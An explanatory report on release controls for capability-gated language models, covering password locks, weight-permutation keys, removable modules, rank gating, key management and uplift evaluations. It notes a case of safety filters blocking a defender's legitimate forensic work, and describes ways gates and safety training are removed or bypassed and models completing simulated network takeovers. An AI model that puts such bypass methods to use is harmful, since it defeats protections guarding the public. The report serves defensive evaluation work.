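# Release controls for capability-gated language models: risk evaluation, adaptive red-teaming, key management and other safeguards before deployment

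## What is a capability-gated model, and what must be shown before its release?

A capability-gated language model makes some of its capabilities available only to users with a particular authorisation, so two people can ask it the same question and get different answers. Suppose that a user at a virology laboratory whose credentials the developer has checked and an anonymous user both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The laboratory may want the answer for a vaccine. The anonymous user may be a student, or may be someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it, and who has broken that plainly harmful request into routine technical questions. A capability-gated model gives the full answer to the laboratory but not to the anonymous user.

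Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, used this question to show the limits of ordinary safeguards. Safety training teaches a model to judge a request by its wording, but users can lie. Unlearning, further training intended to erase a body of knowledge, removes it for the laboratory and the stranger alike. Any threshold for refusals blocks some researchers and lets some attackers through. Wybitul proposes also using information about the user that is hard to fake, such as an affiliation confirmed by a third party. Everyday questions would need no check, the virology question might need a link to a recognised research facility, and the model would refuse plainly harmful requests from anyone. Wybitul did not build such a system or settle how to verify users and where to draw the categories.

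Treating all users alike has already hurt a defender. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, the company that runs a large public repository of models. Hugging Face preferred Anthropic's Opus model for the forensic work, but its cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so the company used a model it could run itself. With an access level for verified defenders, Hugging Face could have used Opus, provided that it had been verified before the attack.

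### The parts of a gated model

A gate is the mechanism that withholds or opens a capability. A tier is a level of access that gives a defined group of users a defined set of capabilities, such as general chat for everyone or advanced virology for confirmed laboratories. A key is secret information that opens a gate built into the model, and it works for anyone who has it. A credential is an account, token or verified identity that a hosted service checks before it opens a tier, and the service can stop honouring it at any time. The public configuration is the model running without any key. The keyed configuration is the same model with a key applied and the gated capability open.

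One example is McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a small research model with 67 million parameters and a short key file. Loading the weights normally gives the public configuration. The key lists swaps among 5% of the model's attention heads and feed-forward columns. Making the swaps produces the keyed configuration, and making them again restores the public one exactly. McGill-NLP put the key in the same repository as the weights, which is fine for a research model trained on general web text but would defeat the key's purpose in a real deployment. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* introduced this design, called a tiered language model (TLM), in June 2026.

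A gate can sit in the prompt, in the weights or in the service around the model. For a gate in the prompt, the developer trains the model to show the capability only when the user's text contains the right string, which works like a password. A gate in the weights changes the model's computation, as the TLM key does. A gate in the service is software between the model and the user, such as a classifier that blocks answers containing advanced virology unless the user has the right credential.

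*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) uses "gate" more narrowly, only for mechanisms that remove the capability from the running model. It calls a mechanism that leaves the capability intact and blocks only the output a "filter", so the virology classifier would be a filter. Release controls have to cover both, but the distinction matters for testing. A model that scores no better than chance on a virology exam may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it internally without using it in its answers. Testers cannot distinguish these cases from the exam score alone.

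### Open-weight and hosted release

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and modify the model. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a trusted operator controls, and users send requests to the model.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can still do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the model, the host can do none of this to that copy. Its new owner can retrain it, merge it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. Deleting the original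 files does not affect copies that have already been downloaded.

Developers who favour openness accept that release is irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, acknowledges this while calling safe open-weight models public goods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the steps a developer takes before release matter all the more because the release cannot be undone.

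Irreversibility also weakens the tests themselves, because an evaluation examines one version of a model and the people who download it may run others. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed similar protections from a hosted model through the provider's own fine-tuning service, but there the provider can detect the attempt and cut off the account. These attacks removed refusals, a thin layer of behaviour over a capability that was still intact. A gate in the weights is meant to be harder to remove, so the $200 figure is a poor guide to the cost of breaking one. However good the gate is, a developer that releases the weights still loses the ability to monitor, update or revoke the downloaded copies.

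Toh and Jain conclude that the weights of the most capable systems should not be available for public download. The TLM design, by contrast, is meant to let a developer publish everything and still keep part of it locked. Open weights allow private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent audits, and they leave no gatekeeper who could shut people out unfairly. But developers cannot assume that open models are too weak to need a gate. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's frontier closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The best models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

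A gated open-weight release puts the dangerous capability into the published file and relies on a lock to restrict it. A developer can avoid this in two ways. The first is to keep hazardous material out of training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which removing harmful training data was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. However, this leaves vetted laboratories without the capability too. The second is to publish a model without the capability and send authorised users a separate set of add-on weights, known as an adapter. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* objects that adapters are far bulkier than keys, that they complicate the running of a service, and that hiding them keeps outside researchers from studying them. These objections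 are reasonable, but none concerns security. The adapter approach is clearly more secure because the public file does not contain the dangerous capability, so nobody can extract it from there.

### Five claims and the safeguards that answer them

A developer who releases a capability-gated model makes five claims, explicitly or implicitly. The table lists each claim with the kind of finding that would count against it and the safeguard that addresses it.

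| Claim | Finding that would count against it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is dangerous enough to gate | People do no better at harmful tasks with the keyed configuration than without it | Domain-specific risk evaluation, on the keyed configuration |
| Little of the capability remains without the key | Skilled prompting, tools or further training bring the public configuration close to the keyed one | Domain-specific risk evaluation, on the public configuration |
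| The gate withstands informed attack | Someone who knows the design opens the gate without a key | Adaptive red-teaming |
| Keys stay with authorised holders | An unvetted person has a working key or credential | Key management |
| The developer notices a failure of the gate and can limit it | Misuse continues until an outsider reports it, or the developer has no means to stop it | Further release controls |

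A domain-specific risk evaluation tests how much a model adds to harm in one field, such as virology or offensive cyber operations. It mainly measures uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. The evaluation appears twice in the table because it has to run on both configurations. On the keyed configuration, it shows whether the gate is worth having. A gate around harmless material does not improve safety, but users still face the friction, loss of privacy and unequal access that Wybitul counts among the drawbacks of verification.

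On the public configuration, the same tests measure residual capability, which is whatever remains of the gated capability without the key. The score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Testers also have to match what users of the release can do. Users of a hosted public tier can usually only write prompts, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, so testers of an open-weight release have to retrain it too.

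Adaptive red-teaming is testing by attackers who know the defence and change their approach in response to it. A gate in published weights needs this more than most defences, since attackers can work on it in private for as long as they like. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* offers no cryptographic proof that its gate is secure. Confidence in a TLM therefore depends on which attacks have been tried and how skilled the attackers were.

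Residual capability and a broken gate can look identical from outside, because both let an unauthorised user get expert virology out of the model. The remedy depends on the cause. If the knowledge leaked into the public configuration during training, the developer has to train the model differently. If an attacker reconstructed the key, the design has failed. A third possibility is that the gate worked, but the attacker taught the public configuration virology afresh from textbooks and papers. No gate prevents that, so the developer must again ask how much harm the knowledge adds when people can get it elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed systems, which suggests that the answer can quickly become outdated.

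Even a perfect gate does not stop a person with a valid key. Key management covers whom the developer vets, how keys reach them and what happens when one leaks. In a hosted release, the developer can revoke a key or credential (end the access it gave) with a change on the server. A leaked TLM key works on every copy of the weights already downloaded, and the developer cannot revoke it on those copies. Users can also defeat tiers without sharing any secret. Vanagas and colleagues point out that people who pool their outputs get whatever any one of them can obtain, so a developer has to assess tiers in combination as well as individually.

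The further release controls are measures around the gate, such as monitoring, rate limits, staged release and incident plans. In a hosted release they can partly make up for a weak gate, because an operator who sees a breach can repair it. An open-weight developer has far fewer options. Thinking Machines names staged releases and support for defenders, which can slow or reduce the damage but cannot recall a model. So for the same capability, an open-weight release needs stronger evidence beforehand that little of the capability remains without the key, that the gate resists attack and that the keys are secure.

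### Where the recommendations come from

The most direct source, the TLM paper *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, concludes that real deployments will need careful key management, validation at larger scale, testing against stronger adaptive attacks, and evaluation on more realistic restricted capabilities. The paper's Hugging Face page adds only a short summary from Arkil Patel, who submitted it there, and McGill-NLP's model card gives no advice on deployment.

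That list partly overlaps with the four safeguards. Both include key management and adaptive attacks. The paper's list also has a test on realistic capabilities, which would show whether the gate can separate, say, hazardous virology from the ordinary biology around it. The four safeguards instead include a risk evaluation, which would show whether the hazardous part helps anyone do harm. They also include controls around the gate, which are missing from the paper's list and come from work on hosted access and staged release. No single source proposes all four safeguards, but Toh and Jain come closest. They would have a regulator ask whether a system has passed dangerous-capability evaluations, whether its safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, whether someone keeps records of provenance and use, and whether it has a history of incidents. Their questions do not cover the custody of keys.

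All the tests need to be validated at larger scale. The TLM experiments used models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, and the locked capabilities were a new language, the ability to follow instructions, and facts about 400 invented people. These capabilities made leaks easy to measure, but they are harmless. The paper cautions that larger models may leak in new ways.

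## How do the gates work?

Gates in the prompt are the simplest, because a developer can add one by training a finished model to respond to a password. The designs differ most in where the restricted capability is stored while the gate is closed, and this location largely determines which designs could suit an open-weight release.

### A password in the prompt

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid a capability behind a password to check whether the usual elicitation methods would find it. They did not intend the password to restrict access.

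Their recipe uses strong answers from one source and weak answers from another. Each problem can appear in the training set either alone with a weak answer, or with the password before and after it and a strong answer. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) then teaches the model to imitate both sources. In the coding task, the researchers locked DeepSeek-7B-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters. The strong answers came from a copy of that model further trained on GPT-4's solutions, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Without the password, the locked model imitated Pythia's poor code. The researchers did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code.

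Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of prompts. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers without supplying them. A password-locked model still possesses the capability, because fine-tuning has only taught it to use the capability when the prompt contains the password. This is why a few good demonstrations were often enough to get the model to use the capability without the password.

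Other researchers have used the same idea for real access control. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* describes a 2024 method by Tang and colleagues that makes a model refuse every instruction unless the prompt contains the right key. SudoLM, a 2025 design by Liu and colleagues, requires the key only for chosen fields of knowledge. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model behaves as before outside those fields.

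*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) removes the password and has the service determine which features each customer can use. It is designed for paid features, such as mathematics or coding for subscribers, and assumes that the provider keeps the weights and can identify its customers. When a customer connects, the service looks up which features that person has not unlocked and, for each one, attaches an adapter that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. This requires only one adapter per feature, whereas a separate model for every combination of *N* features would require training 2^N − 1 models.

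To make the refusals hard to evade, He and colleagues trained each adapter while disturbing the model's internal signals in whatever way most encouraged it to answer. When they added several adapters together, the model began to refuse everything and produced strings of "Sorry, sorry". They fixed this by limiting the combined adapter to roughly the strength of the strongest single one. In their tests, the model refused all requests for locked features and lost at most 7% of its performance on the unlocked ones. But Locket's adapters only lock features that the base model still has, so anyone who obtains the base model can use them all by leaving the adapters off.

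### A key that rearranges the weights

The secret in a TLM is the arrangement of its weights. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and a feed-forward block made of many small units called neurons. Each entry in a TLM key specifies two heads or two neurons in different layers, which swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The swaps change the positions of the weights but not their values. In the model with 180 million parameters, two swaps of heads and 878 swaps of neurons move about 5% of the weights.

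With this method, the developer has to choose the key before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, because rearranging a finished model damages it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* reports that random swaps covering 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B, an existing open-weight model, cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 74.7% to 50.8%. The layers of a trained network depend on each other's exact outputs, so a misplaced head or neuron disrupts everything after it. After a key was applied to an ordinary 180M model, fine-tuning it in the new arrangement only partly restored its grasp of general text.

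During that stage, the training runs general text through both configurations. For each configuration it computes a gradient, which gives the change in every weight that would improve the prediction of the text. It then uses the two gradients unequally:

$$g_S = \nabla_S\,\ell_K \qquad\qquad g_{\bar S} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_{\bar S}\,\ell_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_{\bar S}\,\ell_K$$

Here $S$ stands for the tier parameters, the 5% of weights that the key moves, and $\bar S$ for all the others. The losses $\ell_{\text{pub}}$ and $\ell_K$ measure how badly the public and keyed configurations predict the next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the general text. The symbol $\nabla$ means the gradient with respect to the weights in its subscript, and $g$ is the gradient that training applies to those weights.

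The tier parameters therefore change only in ways that help the keyed configuration. The public configuration can improve only through the other 95% of the weights, so it comes to rely less on the tier parameters. This prepares it for the second stage, which changes the tier parameters again.

In the second stage, the developer freezes the other weights and trains the tier parameters on the private data, with the key applied. The training minimises

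$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{priv}}}\big[\ell\big(p_K(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big)\big] + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pub}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{pre}}_{\text{pub}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{pub}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

- $\theta_S$ is the current values of the tier parameters, the only weights that change.
- $D_{\text{priv}}$ is the private data and $D_{\text{pub}}$ the general text. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples from one or the other.
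- $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the token that really follows it.
- $p_K(\cdot\mid x)$ is the keyed configuration's set of probabilities for the next token, and $\ell$ is the penalty for giving $y$ a low probability.
- $p_{\text{pub}}$ is the same set of probabilities from the public configuration, and $p^{\text{pre}}_{\text{pub}}$ is what the public configuration predicted at the end of pretraining.
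- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. It is zero when they are identical.
- $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. The main experiments used 0.1.

The first term trains the private capability into the keyed configuration, while the second keeps the public configuration close to its original state. A smaller $\beta$ lets the keyed configuration learn more of the private data, but the public configuration drifts further.

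The second term uses only general text, so the objective does not directly penalise the public configuration for becoming good at the private material. The experiments found separation, but a developer with different data would have to check for it again. The lock also covers only what the second stage adds. If the general text already contains hazardous virology, both configurations learn it in pretraining, and the key does not restrict access to it. A developer who wants to lock virology with a TLM would therefore also have to filter the pretraining data.

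### What the TLM experiments found

The researchers pretrained the 180M model on 18 billion tokens of English web text and the 650M model on 65 billion. They then tried three kinds of private capability.

Fine-tuning the 650M model on four billion tokens of Spanish, a new language for the model, steadily improved the keyed configuration's Spanish predictions, while its English stayed stable. The public configuration did not improve in Spanish or get worse in English. Results for Portuguese were similar.

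For instruction following, they fine-tuned the 650M model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and had another model judge its AlpacaEval responses. Within 500 training steps, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85%, while the public configuration's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, which would fit a head-to-head comparison between the configurations. If so, the public configuration's rate fell because the keyed configuration improved, not because the public one got worse. The separate loss curves support this reading, because the public configuration's performance on English text stayed flat.

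In the strictest test, the researchers invented 400 people, gave each an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the keyed configuration of the 180M model on their biographies. They then supplied three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. The keyed configuration learned to answer correctly for all 400 people, while the public configuration never got one right. Nobody could guess an invented salary from general knowledge, so the score of zero is good evidence that the public configuration does not state the facts in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about a subject such as virology, where a model can work out part of an answer from related knowledge.

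Running every training step through both configurations roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. Running the keyed configuration on only one step in 20 adds about 5% and gave nearly the same quality, but the researchers tested this only on the 180M model. The results above come from models trained with both configurations at every step. The 180M model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality on general text.

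The method extends to several tiers. The researchers gave a 180M-parameter model three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights, and locked German, Turkish and Spanish behind them in that order. A user of the third tier applies all three keys and gets all three languages. Training each new tier could damage the earlier ones, so the objective includes another KL term that keeps each lower tier's predictions on its own private data close to what they were before. The model retained all three languages, and the public configuration hardly changed.

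### Modules that the developer can remove

A TLM keeps the private capability in the published file. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) instead collect each capability in a part of the network that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the method at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and published it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026).

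GRAM widens the feed-forward block in every layer. Beside the large core block it adds one small module for each restricted field, and the outputs add up:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$h_{\text{in}}$ is the signal that enters the block, and $h_{\text{out}}$ is the signal that leaves it. $E_1$ is the core block, which always runs, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 1 when module $i$ is on and 0 when it is off.

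The label on each text determines which weights the training updates. When the model reads a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict it. The training always updates the virology module but updates the core weights only some of the time, with a probability that the developer sets. In the main experiment on real data, this probability was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the core weights as frozen whenever the model reads virology. Freezing the core more often isolates a field better, but the model then learns the field less well. On general text, the training always updates the core and sometimes switches on a random module too, so that general performance does not depend on which modules are present.

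The natural comparison for gating is data filtering, which trains a separate model from scratch for each set of permitted fields and leaves the other fields out of its data. Roland and colleagues measured both methods with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary baseline trained on data from all fields. A ratio of 1 in a field means the model predicts text in that field as well as the finished baseline, and a ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The ideal is 1 for permitted fields and 0 for restricted ones.

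The first experiment used a 26M model and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were treated as restricted. With a topic's module on, GRAM reached a ratio of 0.95 on that topic, against 0.96 for filtering. With the module off, it scored 0.77, against 0.78. The filtered models scored this high without having seen any story labelled with that topic, because much of what helps to predict a children's story is ordinary English. The ratio is therefore useful mainly in comparison with the filtered model's.

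The second experiment used real dual-use material. Roland and colleagues trained an 800M-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp represented specialised code a company might want to protect. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so that a drop in performance on virology would reflect missing virology knowledge rather than unfamiliar formatting.

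GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, permitted fields and restricted fields. It needed one training run to cover five sets of permissions, while filtering needed five. Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with MaxEnt, a form of unlearning that they applied after training. A small amount of fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect, but GRAM resisted the same fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

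GRAM's closest competitor was a simpler method, which trains a model on general text only and then teaches each restricted field to a separate, compact low-rank adapter (LoRA). This did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, which supports the option of publishing a model without the restricted capability and sending authorised users an adapter. But GRAM's four modules worked well together, so one model offers 16 combinations of permissions, whereas performance fell in every field when all the adapters were on at once.

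GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data, filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled virology as general text, and their ratio on restricted fields was 0.85. GRAM ran unlabelled text through every module at once and reached 0.60. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology, but they have not confirmed this. This result matters because no developer can label a whole pretraining corpus perfectly. However, the labels in this test were missing at random, while real labelling errors may cluster in the borderline texts that matter most. Roland and colleagues list that case as an open question.

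The scaling experiment used seven model sizes from 50 million to five billion parameters, with more training data for the larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the ratio on restricted fields fell as the models grew. Larger models still performed better in restricted fields such as virology than smaller ones did, but they fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size. The evidence for the largest models is thin because each method was run only once at two billion parameters and once at five billion. GRAM's result on the permitted field at five billion was also out of line with the trend.

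All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether the model could help someone with a laboratory task. The models had not gone through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it ever will.

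### Privilege levels inside one hosted model

Both the TLM and GRAM require the developer to plan the gate before pretraining. Rank gating, which Vanagas and colleagues tested, instead reduces a finished model's capability separately for each user.

A feed-forward block multiplies signals by large tables of weights, called matrices. Rank gating replaces each matrix $W$ with a product of two others, $W \approx BA$. This product passes every signal through a set of components that have a fixed order. Level $r$ keeps only the first $r$ components, so each level can do everything the levels below it can do and possibly more.

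Cutting components from an ordinary model ruins it, so Vanagas and colleagues trained the model further to work at reduced levels. Each training step ran the full model and one reduced version of it. Half of the reduced versions applied the same level everywhere, and half lowered the level of only one to three matrices, which is closer to what a real restriction would do.

The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 84 of these matrices. Each can be set to one of ten levels, which gives 10^84 possible combinations. A profile is one such combination, chosen for one user. When a request arrives, the service identifies the user and runs the model with that user's profile.

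Each profile has to be found by a search, because no list shows which components hold knowledge of a subject such as virology. The search lowers single matrices to several levels, measures the effect on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and combines the most promising reductions. It rewards a profile for bringing the hazardous score down to the level of guessing but no lower, because a model that scores below chance must still be able to recognise the right answers to avoid them. It also penalises losses in other subjects and rejects any profile that raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, by more than 10%. The profile for biology lowered four matrices and the one for chemistry lowered five. For cybersecurity, the search found no effective profile within the 10% limit. The effects were smaller on new questions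 than on those used in the search.

The fixed order of the components makes it easy to combine restrictions. A user barred from both biology and chemistry gets the lower of the two levels at every matrix. The combined effect on useful abilities is harder to predict. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a history question 10 points above the alternatives, and each restriction reduces that margin by 6. With either restriction alone, the margin is 4 and the model still answers correctly, but with both it is −2 and the model gets the question wrong. Two profiles that each look harmless can therefore do damage when combined. Vanagas and colleagues prove that no general formula can put a useful limit on that damage from the results for each profile alone, so a service with many tiers has to test the combinations it offers.

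Rank gating only works if users can send requests but have no access to the weights. The highest level uses the complete weights, so anyone with the file could run the full model. Vanagas and colleagues also accept that the gating would not survive further training by someone who had the weights, and they limit all their claims to hosted use.

### What a copy of the weights would contain

The table compares the designs by what someone would have after obtaining the weights, whether from an official release or by theft.

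| Design | How the gate closes | When the developer builds it | What the weights contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked model | The model imitates weak answers unless the prompt has the password | After pretraining | The capability, with a learned habit of hiding it |
| Locket | The service attaches adapters that refuse | After pretraining | A base model with every feature |
| TLM | The tier parameters stay in their public positions | Before and during pretraining, then in private fine-tuning | The capability, in an arrangement that does not use it |
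| GRAM with the module deleted | The developer removes the module | Before and during pretraining | The core weights without the module |
| Rank gating | The service drops components for each user | After pretraining | The full model |
| Service-level filter | A classifier blocks requests or answers | After training, outside the model | The capability, intact |

Someone who downloads a TLM has all the weights that the keyed configuration uses, but not their correct arrangement. The security of the release therefore depends on how hard that arrangement is to find or work around. If a developer instead publishes a GRAM model without its virology module, no key can restore the module because its weights are not in the file. An attacker would have to supply virology data and train the model on it.

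A model file without the virology module may still contain some virology knowledge. The core weights were trained on part of the restricted data, some virology texts may have been mislabeled, and ordinary biology overlaps with virology. A developer therefore has to test the core for residual capability.

Locket, rank gating and service-level filters protect the capability only while the provider keeps the weights.

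Of these designs, only the TLM aims to let authorised users unlock a published file with a small secret. GRAM gives up this option so that the public file can leave out the module. A developer could still use one GRAM training run for two releases, publishing the core for everyone and keeping the complete model on a server for users with the right credential.

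## How dangerous is the capability behind the gate?

A developer can learn how dangerous a gated capability is only by unlocking and testing it. The keyed configuration therefore needs its own risk evaluation, with refusals and filters switched off because they can hide the model's knowledge.

Developers need a risk evaluation to decide first whether the gate is worth having, and then whom it should keep out. If the capability lets novices do advanced laboratory work, the gate should exclude most people, but if it helps only trained virologists, they are the users to check closely. The evaluation also shows how much damage a leaked key could do.

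For an open-weight release, testers also have to train away any remaining refusals, since someone with a leaked key could do the same. On a hosted service, someone with a stolen credential still faces the operator's filters, but the developer also needs results without the filters to see how much safety depends on them.

Testers also have to give the model enough tokens to measure its full capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate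 the measure. A developer deciding whether to gate a capability needs the uncapped result, since an attacker can buy more tokens.

Gating makes one part of risk evaluation easier, because testers can give the keyed and public configurations the same tasks and use the difference in performance to measure what the gate controls. Neither the TLM nor the GRAM experiments made that comparison on a dangerous task.

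### Kinds of evidence, from exam questions to people at the bench

Exam questions with fixed answers are the cheapest way to test a model, and models already do very well on them. The most advanced systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). But experts write such questions, in technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

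In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The answers to such tasks may have been in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was worried about such contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, that had become public only that summer. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used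 two flaws that nobody had reported.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, without planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several new flaws, some in widely used software. The model also failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones, despite its perfect score on ExploitBench.

Simulated operations test whether a model can connect many such steps. In a cyber range, for example, the model must take over an artificial network from a given starting point. Of these methods, only controlled trials with people measure uplift directly. Researchers give the model to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two halves. Such trials are slow and expensive, and those published before 2026 that included hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

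The best kind of test depends on the field. A model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, so testing it on a realistic simulated network comes fairly close to measuring the harm itself. In biology, a person still has to do the lab work, and a model's exam score doesn't measure whether that person could.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

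The participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

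The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with one. The result is therefore compatible with models lowering a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

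The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by a standard calculation.

The other measures mostly suggest that the models helped. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and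 colleagues added this analysis after the main results proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison.

The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. But people who used the models more did no better with the cells, so extra use alone would probably not have changed much.

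Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and software that automates laboratory work, which could make one easier. The government release of December 2025 contains a stronger claim, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Its list of headline findings gives no figure for that claim, and the trial supports only a much weaker version.

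A trial of a gated model would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the public configuration and one with the keyed configuration. The difference in performance between the last two groups is the uplift that the gate controls. At the success rates in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the three groups would need more than 900 people in total, which few developers will recruit before each release. Counting the steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues also did, gets more information from a smaller trial.

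### Attacks on simulated networks

The cyber evidence has moved much faster. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It completed 22 steps on average over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows results on AISI's ranges over the year.

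| Range | Reported | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
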